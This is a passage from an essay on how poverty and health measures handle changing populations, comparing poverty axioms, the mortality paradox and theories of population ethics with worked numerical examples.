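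A defender could appeal to Harsanyi's newborn, who doesn't know whose life they will get and would rather have ten extra years out of poverty than in it. But the survey covered only choices within one life. A respondent who refuses the drug gives up years of their own life to keep a better standard of living, while a poor patient whom the hospital turns away gets nothing in return for the years they lose.

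Health economists have argued for decades over the same problem with disability. All else being equal, extending a disabled person's life produces fewer QALYs than extending a healthier person's, and critics call this discrimination. According to *The QALY is ableist*, defenders reply that most people say they would give up some of their remaining life for better health. Defenders conclude that a year in poor health is worth less, and that health services have to take this into account to use their money efficiently. Like the drug survey, this evidence is about choices within one person's life, so it doesn't directly show how to choose between different people's lives.

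American law partly adopts the critics' position. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, explain that the Inflation Reduction Act bars Medicare's administrators from using standard QALYs to set maximum drug prices. One alternative is the "equal value of life years gained", which gives every added year the same credit, whoever receives it. Lakdawalla and Doctor illustrate the difference with a treatment that raises the chance of surviving a period from 10% to 100%. Quality of life in that period is 0.8 for patients without a prior disability and 0.4 for those with one. The treatment is worth 0.72 QALYs to the first group and 0.36 to the second, but 0.90 to both under the equal-value measure.

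Applied to poverty, the equal-value rule would give the hospital 10 for either patient. In an index that gives each status a fixed score, saving someone earns the score for their status, poor or non-poor, minus the score for being dead. If the two gains must be equal, being poor and being non-poor must have the same score, so lifting someone out of poverty earns nothing. Theta is then 0, and PALE is just life expectancy.

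The equal-value measure avoids this by scoring changes from a starting point. It gives full credit for added years, and also credits improvements in years that people would have lived anyway. But the same outcome can then receive different scores. Suppose one programme extends a poor patient's life by ten years, and another then lifts the patient out of poverty for those ten years. At a theta of 0.75, the first scores 10 and the second 7.5, for a total of 17.5. A single programme that does both scores only 10, the same as if it had left the patient poor.

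Paulden, Sampson, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) found in *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total and Equal Value* that the equal-value measure can produce unstable rankings of treatments, a problem that ordinary QALYs don't have. They also criticized a related measure, health years in total, because adding a third treatment to the comparison can change how it ranks the other two. A published response, *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, defends health years in total on the grounds given in its title. Even if patients have such preferences, an agency whose score depends on how it divides its programmes can raise the score without helping anyone.

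The equal-value rule doesn't remove the need for theta either, because someone has to decide how much credit to give for lifting living people out of poverty. In health, *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* likewise objects that the equal-value measure still relies on the quality-of-life questionnaires behind QALYs. One widely used questionnaire asks whether people can perform their "usual activities", so someone whose illness has long restricted their life may score close to the maximum and appear to have little to gain from treatment.

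Counting every year equally also doesn't make every life count equally. In the European data, the poorest Estonian men could expect to live about ten fewer years after 60 than the richest. If a hospital that maximized years of life could save only one of two such men, it would still choose the richer one. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as imposing disadvantages on a group that are disproportionate to the benefits for others, without discriminating directly. Whether the hospital's choice fits that definition depends on whether the richer man's ten extra years justify letting the poorer man die.

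Using theta to compare a cash programme with a health programme is easier to defend than using it to choose between patients. A government can use theta to divide a budget between the two programmes and still forbid hospitals to consider whether a patient is poor. This is still somewhat inconsistent, because the budget calculation must value the years that poor patients gain. Crediting those years in full avoids penalizing clinics in poor districts, as long as the government fixes the starting point before agencies design their programmes.

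## Rules for poverty measures when the number of people changes

Apart from choosing theta, a designer has to decide how a poverty measure should respond when the number of people changes, and the two most obvious answers conflict.

Between 1987 and 1998, the number of people living on less than two dollars a day rose 12%, from 2.5 billion to 2.8 billion. The population grew by about 22%, so the share living on so little fell from 61.0% to 56.1%. Chakravarty and colleagues, who took these figures from the World Bank, observe that economists instinctively say poverty fell. People who run soup kitchens and homeless shelters tend to say it rose, because they have more people to feed and house.

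The difference between the share and the number of people who are poor has caused disputes. Chakravarty and colleagues report that in Ghana the share fell between 1987 and 1991 while the number grew. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) presented the falling share as a success for the policies they had recommended, while critics of those policies could see more poor people in the streets. According to the IMF (2009), the two figures diverge most where the share falls slowly and the population grows quickly, as in many African countries.

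### Rules about arrivals

Economists built the standard poverty measures on intuitions about unchanging populations, as Kanbur, in *Three Conundrums in Measuring Poverty with a Changing Population*, points out. To cover populations that grow, they have proposed further rules, or axioms:

- **Replication invariance:** copying the whole population, with all its incomes, leaves measured poverty unchanged.
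- **Income focus:** raising the income of someone who is not poor makes no difference.
- **Population focus:** adding someone who is not poor makes no difference.
- **Poverty growth:** adding a poor person raises measured poverty.
- **Non-poverty growth:** adding someone who is not poor lowers measured poverty.

Sen's two requirements are that measured poverty must fall when a poor person's income rises (monotonicity) and rise when a poor person's money goes to someone richer (the transfer rule).

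| Rule | Headcount ratio | Average squared gap | Number of poor people | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Income focus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population focus | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poverty growth | Yes, unless everyone is poor | Only if the newcomer's squared gap is above the average | Yes | Yes |
| Non-poverty growth | Yes, if anyone is poor | Yes, if anyone is poor | No | No |
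| Transfer | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### Two impossibility results

None of the four measures satisfies the transfer rule and both growth rules. Kundu and Smith (1983) proved in *An impossibility theorem on poverty indices* that no measure can. Their result uses Sen's strict version of the transfer rule, under which poverty must rise even if the money lifts the recipient over the poverty line.

To see why, set the poverty line at 10 and start with two people, on 4 and 20:

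1. Adding a person on 9, who is poor, must raise poverty. Incomes of 4, 9 and 20 are therefore worse than 4 and 20.
2. Adding a person on 10 instead, who is not poor, must lower poverty. Incomes of 4 and 20 are therefore worse than 4, 10 and 20.
3. Moving one unit from the person on 4 to the person on 9 must raise poverty. Incomes of 3, 10 and 20 are therefore worse than 4, 9 and 20.

Step 2 requires a gap on the poverty scale between the score for 4 and 20 and the score for 4, 10 and 20. Steps 1 and 3 put the scores for 3 and 20 and for 3, 10 and 20 above that gap. The same argument works for any two incomes below 5, even 3.99 and 4, so every such income needs its own gap, separate from the others. Each gap contains at least one fraction. A numbered list can hold all the fractions, but no such list can hold every number between 0 and 5. The scale therefore has too few separate gaps for every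 income below 5.

This is a limited obstacle because the argument only works if incomes can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If incomes come in whole cents, a measure can satisfy all three rules by adding up the squared gaps and subtracting a tiny amount for each person who is not poor. That amount must be smaller than the squared gap of someone one cent below the poverty line, so the number of non-poor people would hardly affect the score.

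Hassoun and Subramanian (2012), in *An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons*, found a conflict between replication invariance and population focus, which remains when incomes are rounded to cents. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, gives a very short proof, which also works with a poverty line of 10. Suppose one person has an income of 2. Under replication invariance, two people on 2 have the same measured poverty as that one person. Under population focus, so do two people on 2 and 12. Measured poverty must therefore be the same for 2 and 2 as for 2 and 12. But the only difference is that one person has escaped poverty, so monotonicity requires measured poverty to be lower for 2 and 12.

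The proof uses monotonicity only for a person who crosses the poverty line, and even the headcount ratio falls in that case. A designer who wants a measure that falls when people are lifted out of poverty must therefore give up either replication invariance or population focus. Replacing monotonicity with the transfer rule doesn't avoid this choice. Population focus allows a well-off person to join the population without changing measured poverty, and a gift from that person to a poor one then has the same effect as a rise in the poor person's income.

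The average gap among poor people alone satisfies both replication invariance and population focus, but it does not reflect how many people are poor. In the ten-person example, lifting the person on 9 over the line raises this average from 0.43 to 0.6. Subramanian (2012), in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, gives a more extreme case with a poverty line of 100. If one person in a million has nothing and everyone else has 100, the score is 1. If all million people have 0.01, the score is 0.9999, which counts as less poverty.

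### Whether rich arrivals reduce poverty

Hassoun defends a weaker rule than population focus. Under the "no mere addition" axiom, adding someone who is not poor must never lower measured poverty, though it may raise it. Suppose 100 rich people join a population of 100 poor people. The headcount ratio drops from 100% to 50%, though the original 100 people are exactly as poor as before. Hassoun hopes no one will think poverty has decreased in this case.

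A poverty measure can also fall when someone becomes poor, if enough people who are not poor arrive. In another of Hassoun's examples, the poverty line is 4, two people have 1 and four people have 4. One of the four drops to 3, and two more people with 4 arrive. The average squared gap falls from 0.188 to 0.148, although one more person is poor and none of the original six has gained anything.

The main objection is that the proportion of people who are poor matters. Under what Subramanian calls the likelihood principle, a population is poorer if a randomly chosen member is more likely to be poor. Hassoun replies that this proportion measures something other than the amount of poverty, such as how easily a population could deal with it. Swaziland might be poorer than China because a higher proportion of its people are poor, even if it has fewer poor people and so less poverty.

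How poor a society is and how much poverty it contains are both reasonable things to measure. Hassoun allows that someone who didn't know which person they would be might sensibly choose the society with the smaller share of poor people. An agency deciding how many food parcels to buy, however, needs to know how many people are poor.

Subramanian goes further than Hassoun and considers it inconsistent to accept income focus while rejecting population focus, although most poverty measures satisfy the first and violate the second. This claim is too strong, because the chance that a random person is poor depends on how many people are not poor, but not on how rich they are. Anyone who cares about that chance has a good reason to accept income focus and reject population focus.

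### Adding up the gaps of the poor

Bossert and colleagues side with the number. Their "extended focus" rule makes both the incomes and the existence of non-poor people irrelevant to measured poverty. They combine it with five other rules:

- Names don't matter.
- Poverty rises when a poor person's income falls.
- People whose incomes are the same in two populations of equal size don't affect which has more poverty.
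- Small changes in incomes at or below the line never make the ranking jump.
- If everyone in two populations of equal size is poor, raising the line doesn't change which has more poverty.

They prove that the only measures satisfying all six rules rank populations by

poverty = sum over the poor of [g(z) − g(y)]

where z is the poverty line, y is a poor person's income and g is any continuous function that rises with income. If the measure must also respect transfers among the poor and give the same ranking in any currency, g has to be a logarithm or a power between 0 and 1. With the logarithm, the ten people score 2.23, of which the person on 2 contributes 1.61.

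Bossert and colleagues defend measuring total poverty with an example of two countries, one with 100 million inhabitants and the other with 10 million. Each has five million equally poor people. An aid agency can lift two million people out of poverty in the large country, cutting its poverty rate from 5% to 3%, or one million in the small country, cutting its rate from 50% to 40%. Bossert and colleagues would help the two million, because they reject treating people differently according to where they live. Their argument is persuasive for an agency with a fixed budget, since the small country's rate falls more only because fewer of its people are not poor.

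The choice of measure also affects whether poverty in the United States appears to have risen or fallen between 2003 and 2012. The number of poor people rose by 7.6% and the population by 8.4%, so the headcount ratio fell slightly. The average squared gap fell by 1.6%, but the logarithmic sum rose.

### Measures between the share and the number

Chakravarty and colleagues wanted a family of measures that could represent either view. They dropped replication invariance and showed that their remaining rules lead to

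index = sum of individual poverty − c × w(n)

Individual poverty can be a squared gap, n is the size of the population, and w is a function that rises with n. The weight c determines how much credit the index gives for population size. (Chakravarty and colleagues call this weight alpha, but it has nothing to do with the power alpha in the FGT measures.)

They suggest log(1 + n) for w. With squared gaps, the ten people then give these changes in the index, where a minus sign means less measured poverty:

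| Weight c | Whole population doubles | A non-poor person arrives | The person on 2 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.46 | +0.09 | −0.74 |
| 0 | +0.81 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 1 | +0.16 | −0.09 | −0.54 |
| 2 | −0.48 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| 7 | −3.72 | −0.61 | +0.03 |

At a weight of 0, the index is a plain sum and satisfies population focus. With a positive weight, the index falls when non-poor people join the population, as non-poverty growth requires. If the number of poor people grows more slowly than the population, the index can still rise with a small positive weight, but it falls with a large enough one, as the headcount ratio would.

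Kundu and Smith's result still applies to the index. At a weight of 1, another person with an income of 9 would add 0.01 to the sum, but the deduction for population size would grow by 0.09, so the index would fall even though one more person was poor.

The logarithm also makes the weight hard to choose. Doubling a large population always adds about 0.69 to log(1 + n), but it doubles the sum of individual poverty. A weight that matters for ten people is therefore negligible for a country. If the sum is the number of poor people, the index for the world falls from 1987 to 1998 only if the weight is above about 1.5 billion. Using n instead of its logarithm avoids this problem, because the deduction per person is then the same in a population of any size.

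Other compromises multiply the two figures. Subramanian adapts Eduardo Arriaga's 1970 measure of urbanization to poverty by multiplying the number of poor people by the headcount ratio. Subramanian's own version multiplies the square root of the number of poor people by one plus the headcount ratio. Doubling a population raises this version by 41%, while the headcount ratio stays the same and the number of poor people doubles. Both products put world poverty about 3% higher in 1998 than in 1987, a difference hardly larger than the rounding in the published figures. Subramanian also suggests reporting the headcount ratio and the number of poor people side by side, which is easier to understand than either product.

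### The same rules applied to deaths

All these measures are snapshots, so a rule about adding a person also determines what happens when that person dies.

| Rule | Effect of an arrival | Effect of a death |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty growth | A poor arrival raises poverty | A poor person's death lowers poverty |
| Non-poverty growth | A non-poor arrival lowers poverty | A non-poor person's death raises poverty |
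| Population focus | A non-poor arrival has no effect | A non-poor person's death has no effect |
| No mere addition | A non-poor arrival never lowers poverty | A non-poor person's death never raises poverty |
| Replication invariance | Doubling the number at every income has no effect | Halving the number at every income has no effect |

The poverty growth rule, applied in reverse, requires measured poverty to fall whenever a poor person dies. Any measure that satisfies the rule therefore has the mortality paradox.

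Using sums instead of averages makes the problem more widespread. An agency judged on a sum of gaps gains nothing by attracting rich residents, which is the advantage Hassoun and Bossert and colleagues wanted. But as the removal test showed, the agency gains from the death of any poor person. An epidemic that killed half the people at every income would leave the average gap unchanged but halve the sum. In the aid example, saving two million people in the large country who then remained poor would result in a higher sum than letting them die.

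Multiplying the headcount ratio by the number of poor people doesn't help either. When the person on 2 dies, the product falls by 51%, more than either figure does alone.

Hassoun acknowledges that a sum of gaps falls when poor people die, but replies that the sum only describes how much poverty there is, so its fall is no reason to kill anyone, and that using any measure for policy takes "at least a modicum of good judgement". That defence works for a researcher but is much weaker for an official with a target, and Hassoun begins the paper by noting that poverty measures guide the policies of international institutions. Hassoun also criticizes the standard indices because, as guides to policy, they would favour bringing in rich people over helping the poor, but concedes in a footnote that a sum of gaps does worse by the same test.

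In Chakravarty and colleagues' family, a large enough weight on population size reverses the effect. At a weight of 7, the death of the person with an income of 2 raises the index slightly. But adding that person to the other nine would then lower the index, even though it adds someone destitute and helps nobody. Total income avoids rewarding deaths in the same way, because it rises whenever someone with any income arrives. Any snapshot measure depends only on the people alive at the time, so if a poor person's arrival raises measured poverty, that person's death must lower it.

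## Deaths and births under theories of population ethics

A snapshot of welfare gives the same score whether a missing person has died or was never born. Most theories of population ethics can distinguish the two when applied to whole lives. We can then ask of each theory whether a badly-off person's death counts as an improvement, and whether it would have been better if that person had never been born.

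Suppose Ada and Ben are the only people who ever live. They are born in the same year and both live to 80, Ada with a welfare of 1 a year and Ben with 0.5. Philosophers usually set the scale so that a lifetime total of zero is as good for the person as a life with no experiences, and any life above zero is worth living. Ben's lifetime total is 40, so his life is worth living, though it is worse than Ada's.

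| | Both live to 80 | Ben dies at 40 | Ben is never born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's lifetime welfare | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ben's lifetime welfare | 40 | 20 | – |
| Average among the living when Ada is 60 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Average lifetime welfare | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Total lifetime welfare | 120 | 100 | 80 |

If Ben dies at 40, average welfare among the living rises from 0.75 to 1. But average lifetime welfare falls from 60 to 50, because Ben is still one of the two people who ever lived and his lifetime welfare is now 20 instead of 40. Averaging lifetime welfare therefore removes the reward for Ben's death, but not the reward for preventing his birth, since the average would be 80 if Ada were the only person who ever lived.

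### Adding up each life before comparing lives

Cowen (1989) claimed in *Normative population theory* that maximizing an average means recommending deaths. This is true only of averages over the people alive at one moment. Hurka (1982) had already shown in *Average Utilitarianisms* that the result depends on the order of the calculation, and listed several philosophers, including Robert Nozick and Peter Singer, who had made the claim about deaths without specifying which average they meant.

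One method is to average over the people alive in each year and then add up the years. With Ada and Ben, this gives 60 if both live to 80 and 70 if Ben dies at 40. The other method is to add up the years in each life and then average over lives, which gives 60 if both live to 80 and 50 if Ben dies at 40. Hurka illustrates the first method with a world in which almost everyone has 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person has 900, on a scale where the happiest person today has 10. Under the first method, the person with 900 would still have to die.

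If welfare is also averaged within each life, an early death can again count as an improvement. Someone who has enjoyed 1,000 units a year so far and can expect 900 a year in future would lower their own lifetime average by staying alive. Ben's life averages 0.5 a year whether it lasts 40 years or 80, so his early death would make no difference to his average. Measures that average a person's poverty over the years they lived have the same weakness.

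In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) defends a version of averaging and identifies a less obvious mistake. Suppose a statistician scores each person's lifetime welfare, averages the scores of the people alive each year, and adds up the yearly averages. One person lives to 80 with a score of 90. Another either lives to 80 with a score of 50 or dies at 70 with a score of 48.

- If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each of 80 years, for a total of 5,600.
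- If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, for a total of 5,730.

The early death improves the score by 130 because a low-scoring life no longer pulls down the last ten averages, even though it deprives the person of ten years that would have been good overall. Grill avoids this by counting each life once, in the year it begins.

Summing welfare period by period can also give a different verdict from summing it over whole lives. In *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) imagine two people who could both live for two periods, Yuriko with a welfare of 20 in each and Bruno with 5. If a theory subtracts a critical level above 5 from everyone's welfare in each period, the second period scores better without Bruno. If the theory sums lifetime welfare instead, his death after the first period makes the outcome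 worse, because his lifetime welfare is 5 rather than 10.

When a theory is applied to whole lives, Ben's death does not change the size of the population. The same two people have lived, and one of them is worse off. Any theory that satisfies the strong Pareto principle ranks this as a loss, because under that principle an outcome is worse if it is worse for somebody and better for nobody. The total, average and critical-level views all satisfy the principle.

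Adding up each year's welfare is one way to score a life, but it would make 100,000 years at 0.001 a year a better life than Ada's. Hurka compares this with the repugnant conclusion, a well-known objection to adding up welfare across people. Cowen uses the name "Methuselah's Paradox" for a similar case, in which someone prefers a shorter, more intense life to a very long one with a higher total. A designer who shares this preference can give later years less weight. Ben's early death still counts as a loss as long as every additional good year adds something to the score.

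### When an early death still improves the score

Suppose Ben falls ill at 40 and each later year would lower his lifetime welfare by 0.25. His lifetime welfare is 20 if he dies at once and 10 if he lives to 80, so any theory that satisfies strong Pareto ranks his early death as better. Grill accepts this and finds it intuitive, but adds that it does not mean anyone should bring about the death.

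That is a reasonable view of someone in untreatable pain who wants to die. It is risky as a general rule for scoring an agency, because the result depends on someone else's estimate of what Ben's remaining years are worth. If an official set the zero point too high and subtracted 0.6 from every year, Ben's ordinary healthy years would be worth −0.1 each and his death would again improve the score. This is the same error as setting theta above 1. Lifetime scoring does at least rank treatment first, because Ben's lifetime welfare returns to 40 if a doctor can restore his later years to 0.5.

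Negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts, can favor painless killing even when it judges whole lives. Karl Popper had suggested replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone now alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to use the weapon to reduce suffering.

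The same reasoning applies to a single person. Suppose each of Ben's years contains 0.7 of happiness and 0.2 of suffering, for the net 0.5 in the example. His lifetime suffering is 16 if he lives to 80, 8 if he dies at 40 and zero if he is never born. Living longer can never reduce his total suffering, so by this measure it is always best for him to die immediately. Ada's death would also improve the score if she had any suffering ahead of her. A poverty index that only adds up the years people spend in poverty has the same fault.

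According to Knutsson (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the argument three years before R. N. Smart. Hedenius directed it against a view he held himself, that no amount of good can make up for some evils. It is doubtful that Popper held the view R. N. Smart attacked. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, in a later essay also called *Negative utilitarianism*, thought that a charitable reader should not attribute it to Popper. Reducing suffering can be a sensible priority for governments without being their only goal, but it becomes the only goal for people judged on an index that measures nothing else.

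### Whether Ben should have been born

Lifetime averages give a poor answer to the second question, because the value of a new life depends on how well everyone else's life goes. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) gives the example of a parent with a disabled child, in a world where the only person who ever lived apart from this family is Euclid. The parent can spend money on the child, raising the child's lifetime welfare from 0 to 5, or spend the same money on having a second child, whose lifetime welfare will be 6. The parent's lifetime welfare is 6 either way.

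If Euclid's lifetime welfare was 4, the average is 5 when the parent helps the first child and 4 when the parent has a second. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child becomes the better choice even though nothing about the family has changed. The philosopher Derek Parfit likewise complained in 1984 that, if averages decide, research on ancient Egypt could affect whether someone should have a child today.

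Averages can also favour creating people whose lives are bad. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, describes a population of one person with a welfare of 100. Adding two people with 1 each lowers the average to 34, while adding one person with −1 lowers it only to 49.5. Judged by the average, it is therefore better to add the person whose life is not worth living, which Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion.

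Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, avoids both problems. Ben's existence raises the total from 80 to 120, and Euclid makes no difference. But the theory implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that however good a population's lives are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. For example, ten billion people with lifetimes as good as Ada's have a total welfare of 800 billion. A trillion people with a lifetime welfare of 1 rank higher, with a total of 1,000 billion.

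Under total utilitarianism, a birth can also make up for a death. If Ben dies at 40, but someone new is born and lives for 40 years at 0.5 a year, the total is 120, the same as if Ben had lived to 80. *Life extension versus replacement* discusses a position called Neutrality, on which this is acceptable and the choice between extending lives and replacing people depends only on total welfare. In the parent's case, the total is also higher with a second child (12) than with help for the first (11). An agency judged on total lifetime welfare could therefore let people die and recover its score by encouraging births.

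### Choosing a critical level

Critical-level utilitarianism applies the critical-level sum to lifetime welfare. With a critical level of zero, it is the same as total utilitarianism.

| Critical level | Both live to 80 | Ben dies at 40 | Ben is never born |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |

Ben's death lowers the total by 20 at every critical level, because the theory subtracts the level from his life whether it is long or short. His birth raises the total if the level is below 40 and lowers it if the level is above 40. Choosing the level is a moral judgement about how good a life has to be before creating it makes the world better, and no fact about Ben can settle it. A designer who uses the lifetime equivalent of a poverty line as the critical level has decided that it would be better if people who will be poor all their lives were never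 born.

A positive critical level also discourages replacement, because the level is subtracted again for each new person. At a level of 30, replacing Ben when he is 40 lowers the score from 60 to 30.

The drawback is again the sadistic conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate it with a critical level of 30. One person with a welfare of −30 scores −60, while four people with a welfare of 10 score −80. The theory therefore ranks one life not worth living above four lives worth living.

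Blackorby and colleagues still defend positive critical levels, arguing that the theory explicitly counts lives between zero and the critical level as a loss, so enough of them will naturally outweigh something bad. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, similarly calls the sadistic conclusion "practically void of content". This argument explains why the conclusion follows, but someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can reject the critical level for that reason. Blackorby and colleagues also argue that the conclusion does not matter in practice if average lifetime welfare is above the critical level, since the best available outcome will then be one with good lives. That reply is better, but it is least reassuring where poverty measures matter most, in populations where most lives are short and poor.

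The philosopher John Broome objects to any fixed level. If the level is low, the theory comes close to the repugnant conclusion. With a level of 30, for example, a population of more than 500 billion people at a welfare of 31 is better than one of ten billion at 80. If the level is high, the theory implies that the births of people who would have good lives are bad.

Many people would rather say that Ben's birth is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, examines how hard it is to build this intuition into a coherent theory. If the intuition means that the world is exactly as good with Ben as without him, whether his welfare is 40 or 60, then the two outcomes with Ben must be equally good. But Ben is better off at 60, and nobody is worse off.

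Blackorby and colleagues keep part of the intuition by using a range of critical levels and ranking one outcome above another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. With a range of 30 to 50, the theory does not rank a world with Ben against a world without him. It still ranks his early death as worse, because the death lowers the score by 20 at every level. This is attractive for someone designing a measure, because deaths count as bad while births that people reasonably disagree about are left unranked.

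### Putting the worst-off first

Maximin ranks outcomes by the lowest lifetime welfare, which is 40 if Ben lives to 80, 20 if he dies at 40 and 80 if he is never born. Like the average, it makes his death at 40 worse than his living to 80 and his never being born better.

Under maximin, most other deaths make no difference, though. If Ada died at 60, her lifetime welfare would be 60 and the lowest would still be Ben's 40. The problem is worse if everyone who ever lived is included, because the most miserable life in history is probably already over, in which case nothing anyone does now can raise the minimum. Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on, so Ada's death would count as a loss.

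Neither rule originally covered populations of different sizes, and the obvious extensions have strange results. *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) describes a version of maximin that compares populations by their lowest welfare level, whatever their size. A population of one person with a welfare of 41 would then be better than a population of a billion people with 80 and Ben with 40.

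The other extension, from *Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1996), uses a critical level. It compares a smaller population with a larger one by adding imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller one until the numbers match, and then applying leximin. At a level of 50, Ada alone is treated as Ada and someone with 50, which is better than Ada and Ben. At a level of 30, Ada and Ben are better than Ada alone, but ten billion people with 80 would also be worse than ten billion and one people with 31, because the imaginary extra person has only 30.

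Zuber's own proposal multiplies the lowest welfare by a weight that can grow with population size, as long as that welfare is positive. Ben's existence is an improvement if the weight for two people is more than twice the weight for one. The weights therefore serve much the same purpose as a critical level, and someone still has to choose them.

Sufficientarians care most about whether people have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1987 to maximize the number of people above a threshold. If the threshold is a lifetime welfare of 50, Ben is below it whether he dies at 40 or 80. His early death therefore doesn't change the count, a fault this objective shares with the headcount ratio.

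Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, correct this by measuring the shortfall. They compare outcomes in two steps:

1. Add up the shortfalls of everyone below the threshold, giving more weight to the worst-off. The outcome with the smaller total is better.
2. If the totals are equal, apply a critical-level sum to everyone at or above the threshold.

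They prove that the critical level cannot be lower than the threshold without violating strong Pareto. With a threshold of 50 and no extra weight for the worst-off, Ben's shortfall is 10 if he lives to 80 and 30 if he dies at 40, so his death counts as a loss. The outcome is better than both if he is never born, because then there is no shortfall. The priority for people below the threshold is absolute, so adding Ben would count as a loss even if a billion people with a welfare of 80 were added with him.

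### Killing as a wrong to the person

Many people think killing Ben wrongs him because he has a right to go on living, whatever his death does to total or average welfare. Grill similarly separates the question of which outcomes are better from what anyone may do. Someone can believe that a world with a higher average is better and still think it wrong to kill a person to raise the average.

This view also explains why the two questions feel so different. Blackorby and colleagues note that people can gain by surviving an illness, but it makes no sense to say they gain by being brought into existence. Killing Ben violates his rights, whereas his parents violate nobody's rights if they never have him.

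R. N. Smart considered a reply of this kind on Popper's behalf. Popper had two further principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and either might forbid the ruler to destroy humanity. R. N. Smart answered that anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would let it override both principles. This argument works against a principle that people weigh against suffering, but not against an absolute ban on killing.

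The appeal to rights has a different limit. Rights can restrict how people pursue a bad index, but they cannot make it safe to pursue. An official who closes a clinic, or never opens one, does not kill the patients who die as a result, so a rule against killing would not protect them. Some of those patients may have a right to treatment, but if the index improves when they die, closing the clinic would still improve it.

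### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Each theory discussed so far has at least one unwelcome result, and philosophers have proved that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. A simple proof, which Arrhenius discusses, needs only two assumptions. The first is that adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. The second is that a population with equal welfare is better than one of the same size with unequal welfare and a lower average.

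1. Start with ten billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 80.
2. Add 990 billion people with a welfare of 1. By the first assumption, this is not worse.
3. Change everyone's welfare to 2. The average rises from 1.79 to 2 and everyone is now equal, so by the second assumption this is better.

A population of a trillion people with a welfare of 2 is therefore better than one of ten billion people with a welfare of 80, which is an instance of the repugnant conclusion. The argument assumes that any two populations can be ranked and that the rankings are consistent.

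The usual way out is to reject the first assumption, as the average and critical-level views do. Arrhenius proved that this is not enough. No theory that ranks all populations purely by people's welfare can satisfy three weak conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
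- For some number of people, adding that many excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same total number of lives that are all barely worth living.

and also avoid three conclusions: the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, and the conclusion that an equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

Total utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion, while the average view and positive critical levels imply the sadistic one. Maximin avoids all three conclusions but violates the third condition, because one slightly bad life outweighs any number of excellent ones. Bossert and colleagues show that their theory avoids the repugnant and sadistic conclusions if the threshold is zero and the critical level is positive. Like maximin, however, it then violates the third condition, because any life below zero takes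 absolute priority.

In a related result, Blackorby and colleagues proved that a theory cannot avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion if its ranking does not depend on the welfare of unaffected people, such as Euclid, and it never counts adding lives that are not worth living as good. They consider this independence more important than avoiding the sadistic conclusion. Their case is strong for a practical measure, because nobody has welfare records for everyone who ever lived.

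Some philosophers would accept the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, answers them with another theorem, which replaces the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a weaker requirement. A more promising response is to leave some populations unranked, as theories with a range of critical levels do. Arrhenius admits that the 2000 theorem fails without a complete ranking, but doubts that a theory based only on welfare can justify an incomplete one.

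These conflicts arise only when outcomes differ in how many people ever live. An early death does not change that number, so none of the theorems prevents a measure from counting lost good years as bad. A designer can therefore rule out rewards for deaths while leaving the question of births open.

The table assumes that a person's life and remaining years are worth living, and that their death or absence affects nobody else. All the theories except the first evaluate whole lives.

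| Theory | Can a badly-off person's death count as better? | Can their never being born count as better? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among the living | Yes, if they are below the average | Yes, if they would be below the average | Rewards early deaths |
| Average lifetime welfare | No | Yes, if they would be below the average | Sadistic conclusion |
| Total lifetime welfare | No | No | Repugnant conclusion |
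| Critical-level sum (positive level) | No | Yes, if they would be below the level | Sadistic conclusion |
| Maximin | No, but it overlooks most deaths | Yes, if they would be the worst-off | One bad life outweighs any number of good ones |
| Critical-level leximin | No | Yes, if they would be below the level | One extra person can outweigh large losses to everyone else |
| Sufficientarian view with a critical level | No | Yes, if they would be below the critical level | One person below the threshold outweighs any number above it |
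| Negative utilitarianism | Yes, if they would suffer at all | Yes, if they would suffer at all | Favours painlessly ending all life that suffers |

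## Institutions rewarded on figures that people can drop out of

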